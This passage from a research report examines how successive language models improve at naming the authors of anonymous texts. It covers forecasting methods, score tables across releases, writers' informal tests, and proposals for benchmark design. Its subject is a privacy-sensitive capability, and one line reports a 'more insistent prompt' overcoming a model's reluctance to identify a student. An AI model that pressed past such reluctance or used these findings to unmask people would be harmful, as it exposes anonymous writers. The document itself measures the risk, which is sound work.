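These findings support parts of both positions, because the sudden changes in individual models are real but can come from a probability that changes smoothly. They also reveal a source of error that testing on more texts can't reduce. A developer usually releases one large model per generation, and a second training run might have produced a different score. Nobody seems to have measured how much the ability to name authors varies between training runs.

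### Predicting abrupt abilities

When small models show no sign of an ability, researchers can make the task easier for them until some of it appears. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), researchers gave weak models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear in smaller models. They used the size of this shift to estimate how large a model would need to be to show the ability without the extra training. In some cases they needed only models trained with a quarter of the compute at which the ability would appear.

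van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, got much further by giving models hints. Their method has three steps:

1. Give small models each problem with varying amounts of help, such as the first tenth of a worked solution, then the first fifth, and so on.
2. Fit one S-shaped curve that relates accuracy to both model size and the amount of help.
3. Extend the curve to a larger model with no help.

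The method works because help and size have similar effects on accuracy. In one test, researchers used models trained with at most a thousandth of the target model's compute to forecast its accuracy on school mathematics problems. Their forecast was within 3 points of the true figure, 25.9%, while an ordinary forecast from the same small models was 13 points too low. Here, the help came from a stronger model that had seen the solutions and influenced each word of the answer. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

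When the task is to name a text's author, the hint could be a list of candidates. A weak model might do better than chance with ten candidates, and researchers could then lengthen the list step by step and extrapolate to the open-world task, which has no list. The studies described here did not try this. It might not work, because the list includes the right name, so a model that has never learned that name could still choose it by eliminating the others.

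Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, instead measured how well models predicted each word of an expert's solution. A model that can't solve a problem may still assign high probability to the correct steps. Forecasts based on this measure had roughly half the error of existing methods when extrapolating to 18 times as much compute. A combination of such measures also ranked 18 models from different families much more accurately than loss on general web text did (a rank correlation of 0.81 against 0.36). Loss may therefore be a poor way to compare different developers' models, though it worked well for Du and colleagues within one collection of text.

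Changes inside a model can also help predict when an ability will appear during training. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 very small models that differed only in their random starting values. Each suddenly learned to continue a sequence it had seen earlier in the same text. Part of the model began attending to the previous token a median of 975 training steps before this happened, about 15% of the training run, while a fall in the loss gave only 50 steps' warning. But when Howe made attending to the previous token useful for another reason, this sign also appeared in all ten models that could not acquire the ability. Combining it with a second sign removed the false alarms.

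Despite these successes, forecasting is not generally reliable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data and found that a simple linear trend fitted task performance closely in only 39% of cases. Small changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. The better methods also need things that author identification lacks. Mathematics problems come with worked solutions, but no standard solution leads from a text to its author's name. Howe's method requires access to a model during training and knowledge of the mechanism behind the ability.

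### Sudden for each writer, smooth on average

Jumps and smooth growth could also coexist because a model is more likely to name writers with more exposure. Each writer might go from unrecognized to recognized between one model and the next while the average score across writers rises smoothly.

Example – A falling threshold (an illustration with invented numbers)

Suppose a writer's exposure is the number of their posts in the training data, and its logarithm to base 10 is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Half of all writers then have fewer than 10 posts, and about 2% have more than 1,000. Suppose also that a model recognizes a writer exactly when their exposure is above a threshold, and that each new model has a lower threshold.

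| Threshold (log exposure) | Posts needed | Share of writers recognized | A writer with 50 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 2% | Not recognized |
| 2.5 | 316 | 7% | Not recognized |
| 2 | 100 | 16% | Not recognized |
| 1.5 | 32 | 31% | Recognized |
| 1 | 10 | 50% | Recognized |

The share of writers recognized grows by 4, 9, 15 and 19 points, with no sudden break. But the writer with 50 posts goes unrecognized until the fourth model. If that writer had tested the first three models on their own posts, the results would not have warned them that the fourth would recognize them.

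The example depends on four assumptions, and each could turn out to be wrong.

**Exposure varies widely between writers.** If the standard deviation of exposure were 0.2 instead of 1, nearly all writers would cross the threshold together. The share recognized would rise from 0.6% to 50% to 99.4% as the threshold fell from 1.5 to 1 to 0.5. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) saw a similar jump in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, where they mixed equally common biographies of invented people into ordinary web text. Small models memorized almost none of the biographies, but above a certain size, accuracy quickly rose to more than 60%. A test whose writers all have similar exposure could therefore show a jump that a broader test would not. Estimating how exposure is distributed among a test's writers would show whether this assumption holds.

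**The threshold falls in equal steps.** Gu and colleagues argue that a model with limited capacity does best to store common facts first, so a rare fact gets no space until the model is large enough. In their experiments, the minimum frequency a fact needed to be learned fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of about 1.15. If the same were true of writers, each step in the table would require a model about 2.7 times as large. Frequency here means a fact's share of the training data. One small model learned almost nothing from biographies it had seen about 3,000 times each, because they made up too little of the mixture. A writer's exposure could therefore fall as training collections grow, even if all their posts remained in the data. Researchers could test the assumption of equal steps by estimating the threshold for several successive models.

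One assumption is that if a model can recognize a writer, its successors can too. *LMEnt* (2025) found that models forget some facts during pretraining while learning others. Developers also change their training data between models. The assumption would be wrong if a model failed to recognize many of the writers its predecessor had recognized under the same test conditions.

The weakest assumption is that **the threshold is sharp**. In five runs on the Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 was wrong every time for 63% of the comments, right every time for 25%, and inconsistent for only 12%. This is limited evidence of a sharp threshold because the model saw the same comment each time. If the threshold were sharp, a model would name a writer from all of their texts or none, but Opus 5.5 named all six people who contributed reviews at least once and was wrong about most of their reviews. More reasoning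 also helped mainly with accounts that were slightly familiar to Fable 5.2, which suggests a range of exposure in which recognition is possible but unreliable.

*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) found a gradual change in a related task. GPT-4.1 produced 100 references to computer science papers, which Niimi compared with the real ones. Accuracy rose with a paper's citation count, with a turning point at around 90 citations and nearly perfect reproduction from about 1,200. The model recalled titles and first authors at lower citation counts than journals and page numbers. The range from 90 to 1,200 spans 1.1 on the log scale, more than two steps of the falling threshold. The sample was small, and citations only roughly measure how often the model saw a paper in training.

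To allow for this in the illustration, suppose a writer's chance of recognition rises gradually with exposure, from 16% at half a unit below the threshold to 84% at half a unit above it.

| Threshold | All writers, sharp threshold | All writers, gradual threshold | A writer with 50 posts, gradual threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% | 4% | Under 1% |
| 2.5 | 7% | 9% | 5% |
| 2 | 16% | 19% | 27% |
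| 1.5 | 31% | 33% | 65% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 92% |

The writer now has some warning, because the third model recognizes about a quarter of their texts. But the average scores are almost the same as with a sharp threshold, so a test that reports only averages can't show which version is more accurate. To find out, researchers would have to test successive models on the same writers, with several texts from each, and report how each writer's chance of being named changes.

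## Scores for recognizing authors across model releases

No published study seems to have given the same texts by human authors to many successive models. The six models that Desai and colleagues asked to name people all came out between September and November 2026, so we can learn little about the longer trend from their scores. There is a much longer record on the related question of whether a person or an AI wrote a text. There are also a few comparisons between neighbouring releases, and some writers test new models on their own unpublished work.

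### Two years of telling human text from AI text

Desai and colleagues gave 860 documents to 72 models from 13 developers, released between July 2024 and November 2026. Each model judged whether a person or an AI had come up with the ideas in a document, and which of them had written the prose. The documents fall into four groups:

- 229 with ideas and prose by a person
- 287 with ideas and prose by an AI
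- 294 with a person's ideas that an AI had written up, rewritten or polished
- 50 stories that people wrote in their own words from an AI's ideas.

A model's answer for a document counts as correct only if both judgments are right. The main score is the average of the four groups' accuracies, so a model that guessed at random or always gave the same pair of answers would score about 25%. GPT-4o (August 2024) scored 27%, GPT-5.2 (December 2025) scored 59%, and Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) scored 91%.

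The documents come from public datasets, which newer models may have seen in training. To check this, Desai and colleagues tested two models on 200 stories newer than the models' training data. Accuracy was at most 3.4 points lower than on the older fiction, so having seen the documents in training can't explain much of the rise. Newer models have probably also seen more AI writing, which may have helped them recognize it.

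The table follows the main Claude and GPT releases. The last column counts every document equally instead of averaging the four groups.

| Model | Released | Average of the four groups | All documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 51.5% | 60.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 58.8% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 62.4% | 72.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 59.7% | 69.9% |
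| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 74.9% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 69.1% | 82.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 78.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 81.1% | 84.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 51.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 50.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 58.6% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 61.4% | 69.2% |
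| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 67.2% | 77.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 85.9% | 87.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September 2026 | 83.7% | 86.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 82.7% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | 80.1% | 84.3% |

Both lines rise a long way overall, but several releases scored lower than the one before. Some of these drops are small enough to be due to chance. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.5 points below GPT-6 Astra over all documents, a difference of about 13 documents out of 860.

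The fall from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 came from documents with human ideas in AI prose. Accuracy on these dropped from 59.5% to 44.9%, or about 43 documents, while the overall score fell by only about two points. Opus 4.8 must have done better on other documents, so it may have set a different threshold between human and AI text. Desai and colleagues also changed the test conditions, running the Opus models up to 4.7 through the API, and Opus 4.8 and the later Opus and Fable models through Claude Code.

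### Fifty stories with a large effect

Some recent gains look larger in the averaged score than they were on most documents. Each group makes up a quarter of the average, so one of the 50 stories counts for half a point, while a document in the largest group counts for less than a tenth.

Opus 5.5 was right about both the ideas and the prose for 32 of the 50 stories, and Fable 5.2 was right about both for 49. That difference of 17 stories accounts for 8.5 of the 10.3 points between the two models' average scores on the stories. Over all documents, their averages differed by 4.4 points.

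The same thing happened between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, whose averages are nearly 19 points apart. Their scores imply that the older model got roughly 10 of the 50 stories right and the newer one about 39. That difference is too large to be luck, so GPT-6 Astra was much better at noticing that an AI had planned a story a person wrote. But all 50 stories come from one dataset, and this is a narrow skill.

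Across all documents, the largest changes between consecutive listed models in each line were gains of about 13 points, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 and from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5. Both gains followed a drop in score, so part of each made up for that drop.

The correlation of 0.94 with the Epoch Capabilities Index means the index accounts for about 88% of the variation in the averaged scores. Despite this close fit, the scores of two neighbouring releases can differ by a few points.

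The labels may also keep scores below 100%. Desai and colleagues count any human text that has been through a language model as AI prose, but the lightest edits in one dataset changed a median of only 2% of the words. A reader could reasonably call such a text human, so scores may level off even while models continue to improve.

### Good detectors that can't name people

The 72-model series on detecting AI text can't replace the missing series on naming people, because accuracy on the two tasks doesn't rise and fall together, as the results for five models in the next table show. The second column gives accuracy on prose, averaged over the four groups. The third comes from a separate test in which the models named the developer of the AI that wrote a text.

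| Model | Human or AI prose | AI developer named | Contributed reviews: writer named | Reddit comments: writer named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 94.4% | 59.9% | 56.0% | 31.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 93.3% | 49.7% | 41.2% | 16.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 93.3% | 44.8% | 40.7% | 10.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.4% | 22.6% | 9.3% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 71.1% | 11.1% | 2.5% | 5.3% |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 were equally good at judging prose, but Opus 5.5 identified the writers of more than four times as many contributed reviews. On Reddit, GPT-6.1 Sol did no better than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a far weaker detector.

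Refusals don't explain the gap, because the Claude models refused more often than GPT-6.1 Sol did. GPT-6.1 Sol can also name authors it recognizes, since it did slightly better than Opus 5.5 on stories. Perhaps its training covered novelists better than it covered peer reviewers and Reddit users.

Recognizing AI prose is a choice between two answers, and a model can learn from a vast number of examples, whereas naming a person requires it to have learned about that particular person and to recall the name. The top four models also score within about one point of each other on recognizing AI prose, so that score could hardly separate them even if it were related to naming people.

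Naming the developer of an AI from its writing looks like a better substitute. Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 developers write 2,542 stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked the five models above to name the developer of the model that wrote each one, without a list of options. These five ranked in the same order as on the contributed reviews. Five models are too few to be sure the two tasks are related, but both require a model to come up with a name. There is no long series of scores for this task either.

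### From Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026 and Fable 5.2 on November 9, 48 days later. Opus 5.5 named the right user for 16.8% of Reddit comments, and Fable 5.2 did so for 31.1%. Fable 5.2 also scored more than 10 points higher on contributed reviews, stories and research papers, and between 6 and 7 points higher on the ICML reviews and public reviews.

The Reddit gain is much too large to be sampling error. With about 1,240 comments per model, the margin of error on the difference would be a little over 3 points if each comment came from a different user, and it is somewhat larger because some users wrote several. The gain still can't be classed as a jump, because there is no earlier trend to compare it with.

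The 48 days are also misleading because Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 belong to different product lines. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 on September 1, three weeks before Opus 5.5. If Fable 5.1 could name more Reddit users than Opus 5.5, part of the gap in scores existed before Opus 5.5 came out. Desai and colleagues did not give the naming test to Fable 5 or Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 also cost more to run, at $195 per 1,000 documents in the human-or-AI test compared with $55 for Opus 5.5, though it used a higher reasoning effort.

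Effort is a smaller problem because Desai and colleagues ran both models at matching settings in the reasoning-effort test described earlier. The scores below are for accounts that each model rated as at least a little familiar.

| Reasoning effort | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 67.5% | 51.9% | 15.6 points |
| Medium | 68.9% | 55.5% | 13.4 points |
| High | 69.8% | 56.0% | 13.8 points |
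| Maximum | 80.2% | 68.7% | 11.5 points |

Fable 5.2 leads at every setting. However, each model rated the accounts for itself, so the two columns may cover different accounts.

Example – The same answers, different groups

Two models each name the same 50 accounts correctly. One rates 70 accounts as familiar, including those 50, and scores 71%. The other rates 90 as familiar, including the same 50, and scores 56%. The scores differ only because the second model rated more accounts as familiar.

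A fairer comparison would use the same accounts for both models and report the score over all of them. The test of naming AI developers comes close, because Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both ran at medium effort on the same texts. Fable 5.2 scored 99.8% and Opus 5.5 scored 97.8% on texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but they scored 35.1% and 19.8% on texts from the other eight developers. The gap on those eight resembles the one on Reddit, and reasoning effort can't explain it. Fable 5.2 seems to know more about less prominent writers, at least when the writers are AI models.

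### A newer Gemini with almost the same scores

Google released Gemini 4 Argon on October 13 and Gemini 4 Carbon four weeks later, on November 10. Desai and colleagues ran both at medium effort.

| Texts | Argon | Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Contributed reviews | 40.7% | 40.3% |
| Research papers | 31.7% | 31.9% |
| Stories | 18.7% | 19.7% |
| Public reviews | 16.9% | 18.8% |
| Reddit comments | 10.0% | 12.0% |

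None of these differences is clearly larger than chance could produce. When Desai and colleagues ran Opus 5.5 three times on one mixed set of 176 texts, its accuracy was 21.6%, 23.3% and 25.6%, so a single model's accuracy can vary between runs by more than the gap between Argon and Carbon.

Carbon was better than Argon at judging who came up with a document's ideas, averaging 88.3% against 79.5%, though again most of the gain came from the 50 stories. A new release can therefore get better at judging whose ideas a document contains without recognizing many more people. Recognition may have barely improved because the two models learned from much the same text, but Google's training data isn't public.

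### A private test that Opus 4.7 passed

Kelsey Piper runs the best-known informal test, in which she gives new models unpublished 1,000-word drafts and asks who wrote them. In a post that appears in SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026), Piper describes this as one of several secret benchmarks, which she reveals only once a model passes. Models "generally give flattering wrong answers", but Claude Opus 4.7 passed in April 2026.

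Piper then tried shorter passages and other kinds of writing:

| Unpublished text | Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 words of a political column | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| A report on a pupil's progress | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| A film review | Right | Right | Wrong |
| A fantasy novel | Right, after about 500 words | Wrong | Not reported |
| A college application essay, 15 years old | Right | Right | Not reported |

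The essay needed a more insistent prompt because Claude was reluctant to identify a student. Piper had also given the film review to Opus 4.6 a week earlier, and it named a different writer. The review is the only text for which the article reports results from two successive Claude models, so most of the evidence for a sudden change is Piper's account of earlier failures. In *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, the blogger thezvi likewise lists fast, reliable author identification among the things previous models could not do.

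In the 72-model series, Opus 4.7 scored 3.6 points above Opus 4.6 on the average of the four groups, which is an ordinary increase. Both results could be right, because one writer can go from unrecognized to recognized in a single release while the average over all writers rises smoothly, as in the example of the falling threshold.

Megan McArdle, a *Washington Post* columnist, repeated the test with unpublished work, and Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes her results. Opus 4.7 needed 1,441 words of a romance novel and 1,132 words of a science fiction novel to identify her, but as few as 124 words of a eulogy for her mother. She had removed some of the more specific biographical details from the eulogy. For both writers, the model needed more text from fiction than from nonfiction, perhaps because the subject matter of fiction offers fewer clues.

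McArdle tried shorter and shorter passages to find out how little text the model needed, and the amount varied from passage to passage. The figures are therefore the lengths of the shortest passages whose author the model recognized, and a typical 124-word passage might not be enough.

### Did the model learn that Piper plays this game?

One reader of Piper's article suspected that Opus 4.7 names Piper because Piper is known for asking models who wrote a text. The reader pointed to the old application essay, which probably doesn't resemble Piper's current writing. Another hint is that Opus 4.7 named Piper as the author of a message that one of Piper's friends wrote.

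The main problem with this explanation is that the benchmark was secret until Opus 4.7 passed it, so the model's training data would have contained little about it unless Piper had mentioned it earlier. Opus 4.7 also identified McArdle from McArdle's drafts, so it doesn't simply answer "Piper" whenever someone asks it to name an author.

The objection is much stronger for later models. Piper's article and the posts about it appeared in April 2026, and Fable 5.2's training data ended in June. The article also prints several of the test passages with the author's name, so a newer model could recall them. Piper will need new passages to keep using the benchmark, and even then a newer model could know from its training data that Piper runs this kind of test.

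When Piper tested passages by friends who publish little under their own names, Opus 4.7 named better-known members of the same social circle. In *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, Mills argues that the model may be choosing the closest match among names it already knows.

Example – The best-known member

If 20 people in a circle write similarly, and a model recognizes the circle but always names its best-known member, that person will find the model right every time they test it on their own writing. But it is right for only one of the 20 writers.

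Rounding off could explain some of Piper's results better than others. ChatGPT and Gemini often guessed other prominent writers whose work is similar to Piper's, while Opus 4.7 named Piper for all five texts. To separate recognition from rounding off, someone would have to give the model texts by many writers from the same circle and count how often it wrongly answered "Piper".

### Reports from other writers

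Semafor reports that its writer Tom Chivers got the same result with part of a 2019 book. This is weaker evidence than a test on an unpublished draft, because the book may have been in the training data. Gwern's *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* lists two more reports of Opus 4.7 recognizing individual people and one about Fable. The list dates from July 2026, when Fable 5 was the only Fable model available, so the Fable report must be about that model.

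The post by Stevens, the minor internet personality whom Claude identified, prompted many attempts to repeat the result, some of which compared releases. One writer gave three paragraphs to Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 and asked only for the author's native language. Opus 4.7 named the writer, while Opus 4.6 named nobody and guessed the wrong language. Another person recalled that a similar test had failed with a model from around the time of Opus 4.1, but Opus 4.7's top guess was correct. A third tried Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 in both normal and private sessions, and all four attempts failed.

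Results also varied without a new release. Stevens got a correct answer at least 90% of the time on one day and about 15% on the next, under what seemed to be the same conditions. Stevens could not explain the change, though the instructions Anthropic gives the model in its chat app include the date, so they had changed. If Stevens had tested one model on the first day and its successor on the second, the successor would have looked far worse.

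One commenter on Stevens's post asked for a test on at least dozens of writers. If a thousand people test Claude on their own writing every week and it recognizes ten of them, those ten may say publicly that anonymity is over, while the other 990 don't report the failure. A more capable model would lead to more such announcements, but so would the publicity from an article like Piper's.

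## Measurements that would support a forecast

Opus 5.5 named the right user for 16.8% of Reddit comments, and Fable 5.2, released 48 days later, did so for 31.1%. Two scores fit many trends, and the table extends three of them.

| Curve through the two scores | December 27, 2026 | February 13, 2027 | May 20, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 45% | 60% | 88% |
| Logistic curve | 50% | 69% | 92% |
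| Logistic curve that levels off at 78% | 48% | 62% | 75% |

The logistic curve multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.2 every 48 days. It can't go above 100%, but the straight line does by the end of June 2027. The last row assumes that models never learn to name the users Fable 5.2 rated completely unfamiliar, who wrote about 22% of the comments.

The curves differ by 5 points in December but by 17 points in May. Two scores aren't enough to tell which curve is right or whether the growth has already stopped. All three curves also depend on the assumption that the improvement took 48 days, although the models belong to different product lines.

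### Errors in the scores

Even a perfectly chosen curve would inherit the errors in the scores. If a model is right about a share p of n texts, and each text comes from a different writer, the standard error is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The standard error of Fable 5.2's score is about 1.3 points on the 1,258 Reddit comments and 4.6 points on the 120 research papers. The true figure will usually lie within two standard errors of the score.

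Extending a line through two scores magnifies their errors. The straight-line forecast for February is three times the newer score minus twice the older one, so a 1-point error in the newer score becomes a 3-point error in the forecast. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the forecast of 60% has a standard error of about 4.4 points, even if progress is linear.

The formula also understates the error when one person wrote several of the texts. A model that recognizes someone in one text will probably recognize them in the next, so the second result adds little information. If each person wrote m texts, the equivalent number of independent texts is:

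n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between a model's results on two texts by the same person. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if the model identifies each person from all of their texts or from none of them.

Example – Six reviewers

Six people contributed the 398 private reviews, an average of 66 each. Treating the reviews as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 points for Fable 5.2's score of 56%. If ρ, the correlation between results on reviews by the same person, is only 0.2, the reviews provide as much information as about 28 independent ones, and the standard error is 9.3 points.

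The Reddit comments came from 860 users, so the correction there is much smaller. With a ρ of 0.8, the standard error would rise from 1.3 to about 1.5 points, and a little further because some users wrote far more than average. Desai and colleagues tested 2,000 ICML reviews both with and without a list of names, and they report a 95% margin of 2.5 points without the list. The simple formula gives 2.2, so they may have allowed for reviewers who wrote more than one review.

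A researcher collecting 1,000 texts should get them from 1,000 different people if possible. Collecting ten texts from each of 100 people would more than double the standard error if the within-person correlation, ρ, were 0.5.

### TruesightBench

*Truesight* proposes a benchmark called TruesightBench, which would measure several related abilities separately. It has three parts:

- Attribute inference. A model reads a short text and chooses the writer's native language, region, age group, education or profession from fixed options.
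- Closed-set identification. The model chooses the author from a list, whose length varies.
- Robustness. The model repeats both tasks on altered texts, for example with the sentences shuffled, the punctuation made uniform, the names of people and places masked, or the wording paraphrased.

The alterations would help show which clues a model uses. If its score for identifying writers' native language fell to chance once punctuation was made uniform, it had probably relied on punctuation. To separate inference from memory, the benchmark would score models separately on texts by recruited writers that were never online and texts by public writers that may be in the training data.

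Under the proposal, researchers would compare a model's score with the scores from random guessing, always giving the most common answer, a conventional classifier that counts features such as small words and punctuation, and people doing the same task. Many of the income scores in earlier studies would have looked less impressive beside the score from always giving the most common answer. Reading the probabilities a model assigns to the options would be preferable to relying on its stated answer, since a chat model may not state a guess it has made.

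TruesightBench would leave out web search, images, inferences that models volunteer in ordinary conversation, and the open-world task of naming an author without a list of candidates. These exclusions keep the benchmark focused, but the open-world task is the closest match to the risk for someone who posts anonymously.

The proposal for the closed-set task specifies a text and a list of candidates, but doesn't say whether the model would see samples of each candidate's writing. Without samples, the names of private writers would be meaningless, and every model would score at chance. The author also leans towards using public texts because recruiting writers is expensive, but this would make it harder to rule out that a model had memorized the texts.

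The author had not started the work when the proposal appeared and didn't expect to for at least a year. No finished version seems to exist.

### Designing a series

A forecast needs a measurement series, in which successive models take the same test under the same conditions. TruesightBench's controls would be a good start, but a series has to stay comparable for years. Researchers who want to build one should:

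- Use private texts by writers who consent to the test. If the texts were public, a newer model could score higher because it had read them in training. The texts also have to stay private during testing. With the ICML reviews, Desai and colleagues sent the companies only the text of each review, scored the answers on their own computers, and used services that don't train on what users submit or don't keep it.
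- Group the writers by exposure, and include some whom no model knows. Opus 5.5 owed about 90% of its correct names to writers it rated 1.5 or more for familiarity, who wrote 45% of the texts. A change in the mix of writers could therefore look like progress.
- Fix the lengths of the texts and of the candidate lists. Researchers could cut each text to 50, 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 words, and run each length with no list and with lists of 10, 100 and 1,000 people. Strong models may get nearly everything right with ten candidates, and weak ones nearly everything wrong without a list, so a single setting would soon stop telling models apart.
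- Freeze the prompts and effort levels. Desai and colleagues ran each model at its provider's default effort, and the defaults differ. Because "medium" can also mean different amounts of reasoning in different models, the series should record how much text each model produced before answering. A separate run with the best known prompt would help show whether the frozen one had begun to hold newer models back.
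- Record probabilities as well as right answers. If one model gives the true author a probability of 0.1% and its successor gives 10%, both may put someone else first and score zero. The successor has nevertheless gained 6.6 bits.
- Test old models before their developers withdraw them. Once a model is gone, nobody can tell whether a change in the test altered the scores. Openly released models are useful as permanent reference points, since anyone who keeps a copy can run it again.

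Example – A different mix of writers

A model that names the author of 50% of texts by familiar writers and 3% of texts by unfamiliar ones scores 24% overall if familiar writers supply 45% of the texts. If they supply 60% of next year's collection, the same model scores 31%.

In the open-world task, models should score close to zero on the writers whom no model knows, and a higher score suggests a leak, such as account information reaching the model. In attribute inference and in closed-set tests with writing samples, scores on these writers show what a model can do with a stranger's text. Another useful group is people who stopped publishing years ago. If a new model names more of them, the gain probably comes from better recall or better reading of style, since they have written nothing new for it to learn from.

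To measure attribute inference, researchers should get the correct answers from the people who wrote the text. They should ask those people any questions about beliefs or personality twice, to see how consistent their answers are and therefore how high a model could score.

A test of this kind is affordable. Two texts from each of 400 writers, at six lengths and with four kinds of list, would need 19,200 answers. That would cost about $3,700 at the price Desai and colleagues paid to run Fable 5.2 on the human-or-AI test, though long lists and writing samples would add to this. With a ρ of 0.8, the standard error at each length would be about 2.4 points for all 400 writers and 5.3 points for a group of 80. Measuring a reliable trend for each exposure group would require more writers.

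A researcher with suitable private texts could start the series with more than two years of scores by giving the naming test to older models as well as the newest ones, if the older models remain available. Desai and colleagues were still able to run GPT-4o, from August 2024, alongside the newest models on the human-or-AI test.

### The number of words for an even chance

A series of tests at fixed text lengths lets researchers report one interpretable figure, the number of words a model needs to be right half the time. If a model names the author of 35% of 200-word texts and 60% of 400-word texts, the figure is about 300 words. This figure should fall as models improve.

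Picking one person out of N takes about log₂ N bits of evidence, so a rough estimate of the figure is:

words needed ≈ log₂ N ÷ bits of evidence per word

A model that extracts 0.1 bits per word would need about 100 words to choose among 1,000 candidates and 66 to choose among 100. A successor that extracts twice as much from each word would need half as many words. The formula assumes that evidence builds up evenly, but it may not in real texts, where one mention of a local custom can reveal more than a page of ordinary prose. Comparing results for candidate lists of different lengths would show how far off the formula is.

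The closest existing measure is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with the METR researcher David Rein, gives a figure of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

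Time horizons also show how long it can take to establish a trend. METR first estimated that they doubled every seven months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original report noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, but only six data points supported this. Later models confirmed the faster growth, with a doubling time of about 3.5 months, or tenfold growth a year instead of threefold. METR's November 2026 estimate was almost the same, at 3.6 months.

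The analogy between words and hours fails in several ways:

- A time horizon can keep growing, but the word count has a floor. A five-word message may contain too little evidence for even a perfect reader.
- Hours of human work are a measure of difficulty. A longer text is usually easier to attribute, but two texts of the same length can differ enormously.
- Without a list, no amount of text will let a model name someone it has never encountered. The figure doesn't exist for such writers, so an average over all writers doesn't either.

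Fable 5.2's results on stories show the last problem. It named the author of only 43.3% of stories over 4,000 words, so it didn't reach 50% at any length tested. A better summary for the open-world task would be the share of writers a model recognizes at least half the time from 400 words.

Each model also has to be tested on the same kind of writing. In the test that Marginal Revolution quotes, the shortest passages from which Opus 4.7 recognized Megan McArdle differed nearly twelvefold in length between a eulogy and a novel, so a change of genre could easily make a newer model seem better or worse.

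### Choosing a predictor

To forecast from past scores, a researcher has to relate them to something that can be projected forward. Release date is the simplest choice, but using it assumes that all developers' models improve at the same steady rate. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, points out that on the Epoch Capabilities Index, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Anthropic's models did the same only in late 2025. A forecast fitted to one company's models could therefore be badly wrong about another's.

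Progress on different tests can also speed up at different times. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the index, looked for an acceleration in four measures of capability and found some sign of it in all but the one based on WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. The naming test by Desai and colleagues also allows no tools and only one attempt, so progress on it might be similarly steady. However, longer reasoning does help models recognize writers they know slightly.

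The capability index avoids the problem of uneven release dates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts models and benchmarks on one scale, so that a model's expected score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. A researcher could treat identifying a text's author as another benchmark and estimate its difficulty from the scores of models already tested.

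The index scores are themselves uncertain. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.2 Pro a score of 155.1, with a range of 153.0 to 157.2. At the frontier's recent pace of 16.6 points a year, that range covers about three months of progress, which is longer than the gap between many releases. The index also correlates closely with the ability to detect AI text, but models that detect it equally well differ widely in how well they name people.

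Observational scaling laws are a more flexible version of the same idea. They use the published scores of existing models, so researchers don't have to train new ones. The researcher reduces scores on many benchmarks to a few underlying abilities, then finds the combination that best predicts performance on the new task. If naming a text's author depends more on factual recall than on mathematics, this method can give recall more weight. It has more quantities to estimate, so it needs data from more models.

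Any such formula has to include exposure, because the Reddit results suggest that a fixed bonus for a better model isn't enough. Compared with Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 had 1.9 times the odds of naming users with 1 to 50 posts and comments in the previous year, and 3.9 times the odds for those with more than 500. Chance or effort settings may explain part of the gap between these two ratios, but a forecast that ignored the gap could overstate the gains for people who post little and understate them for people who post a lot.

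### Pretraining loss

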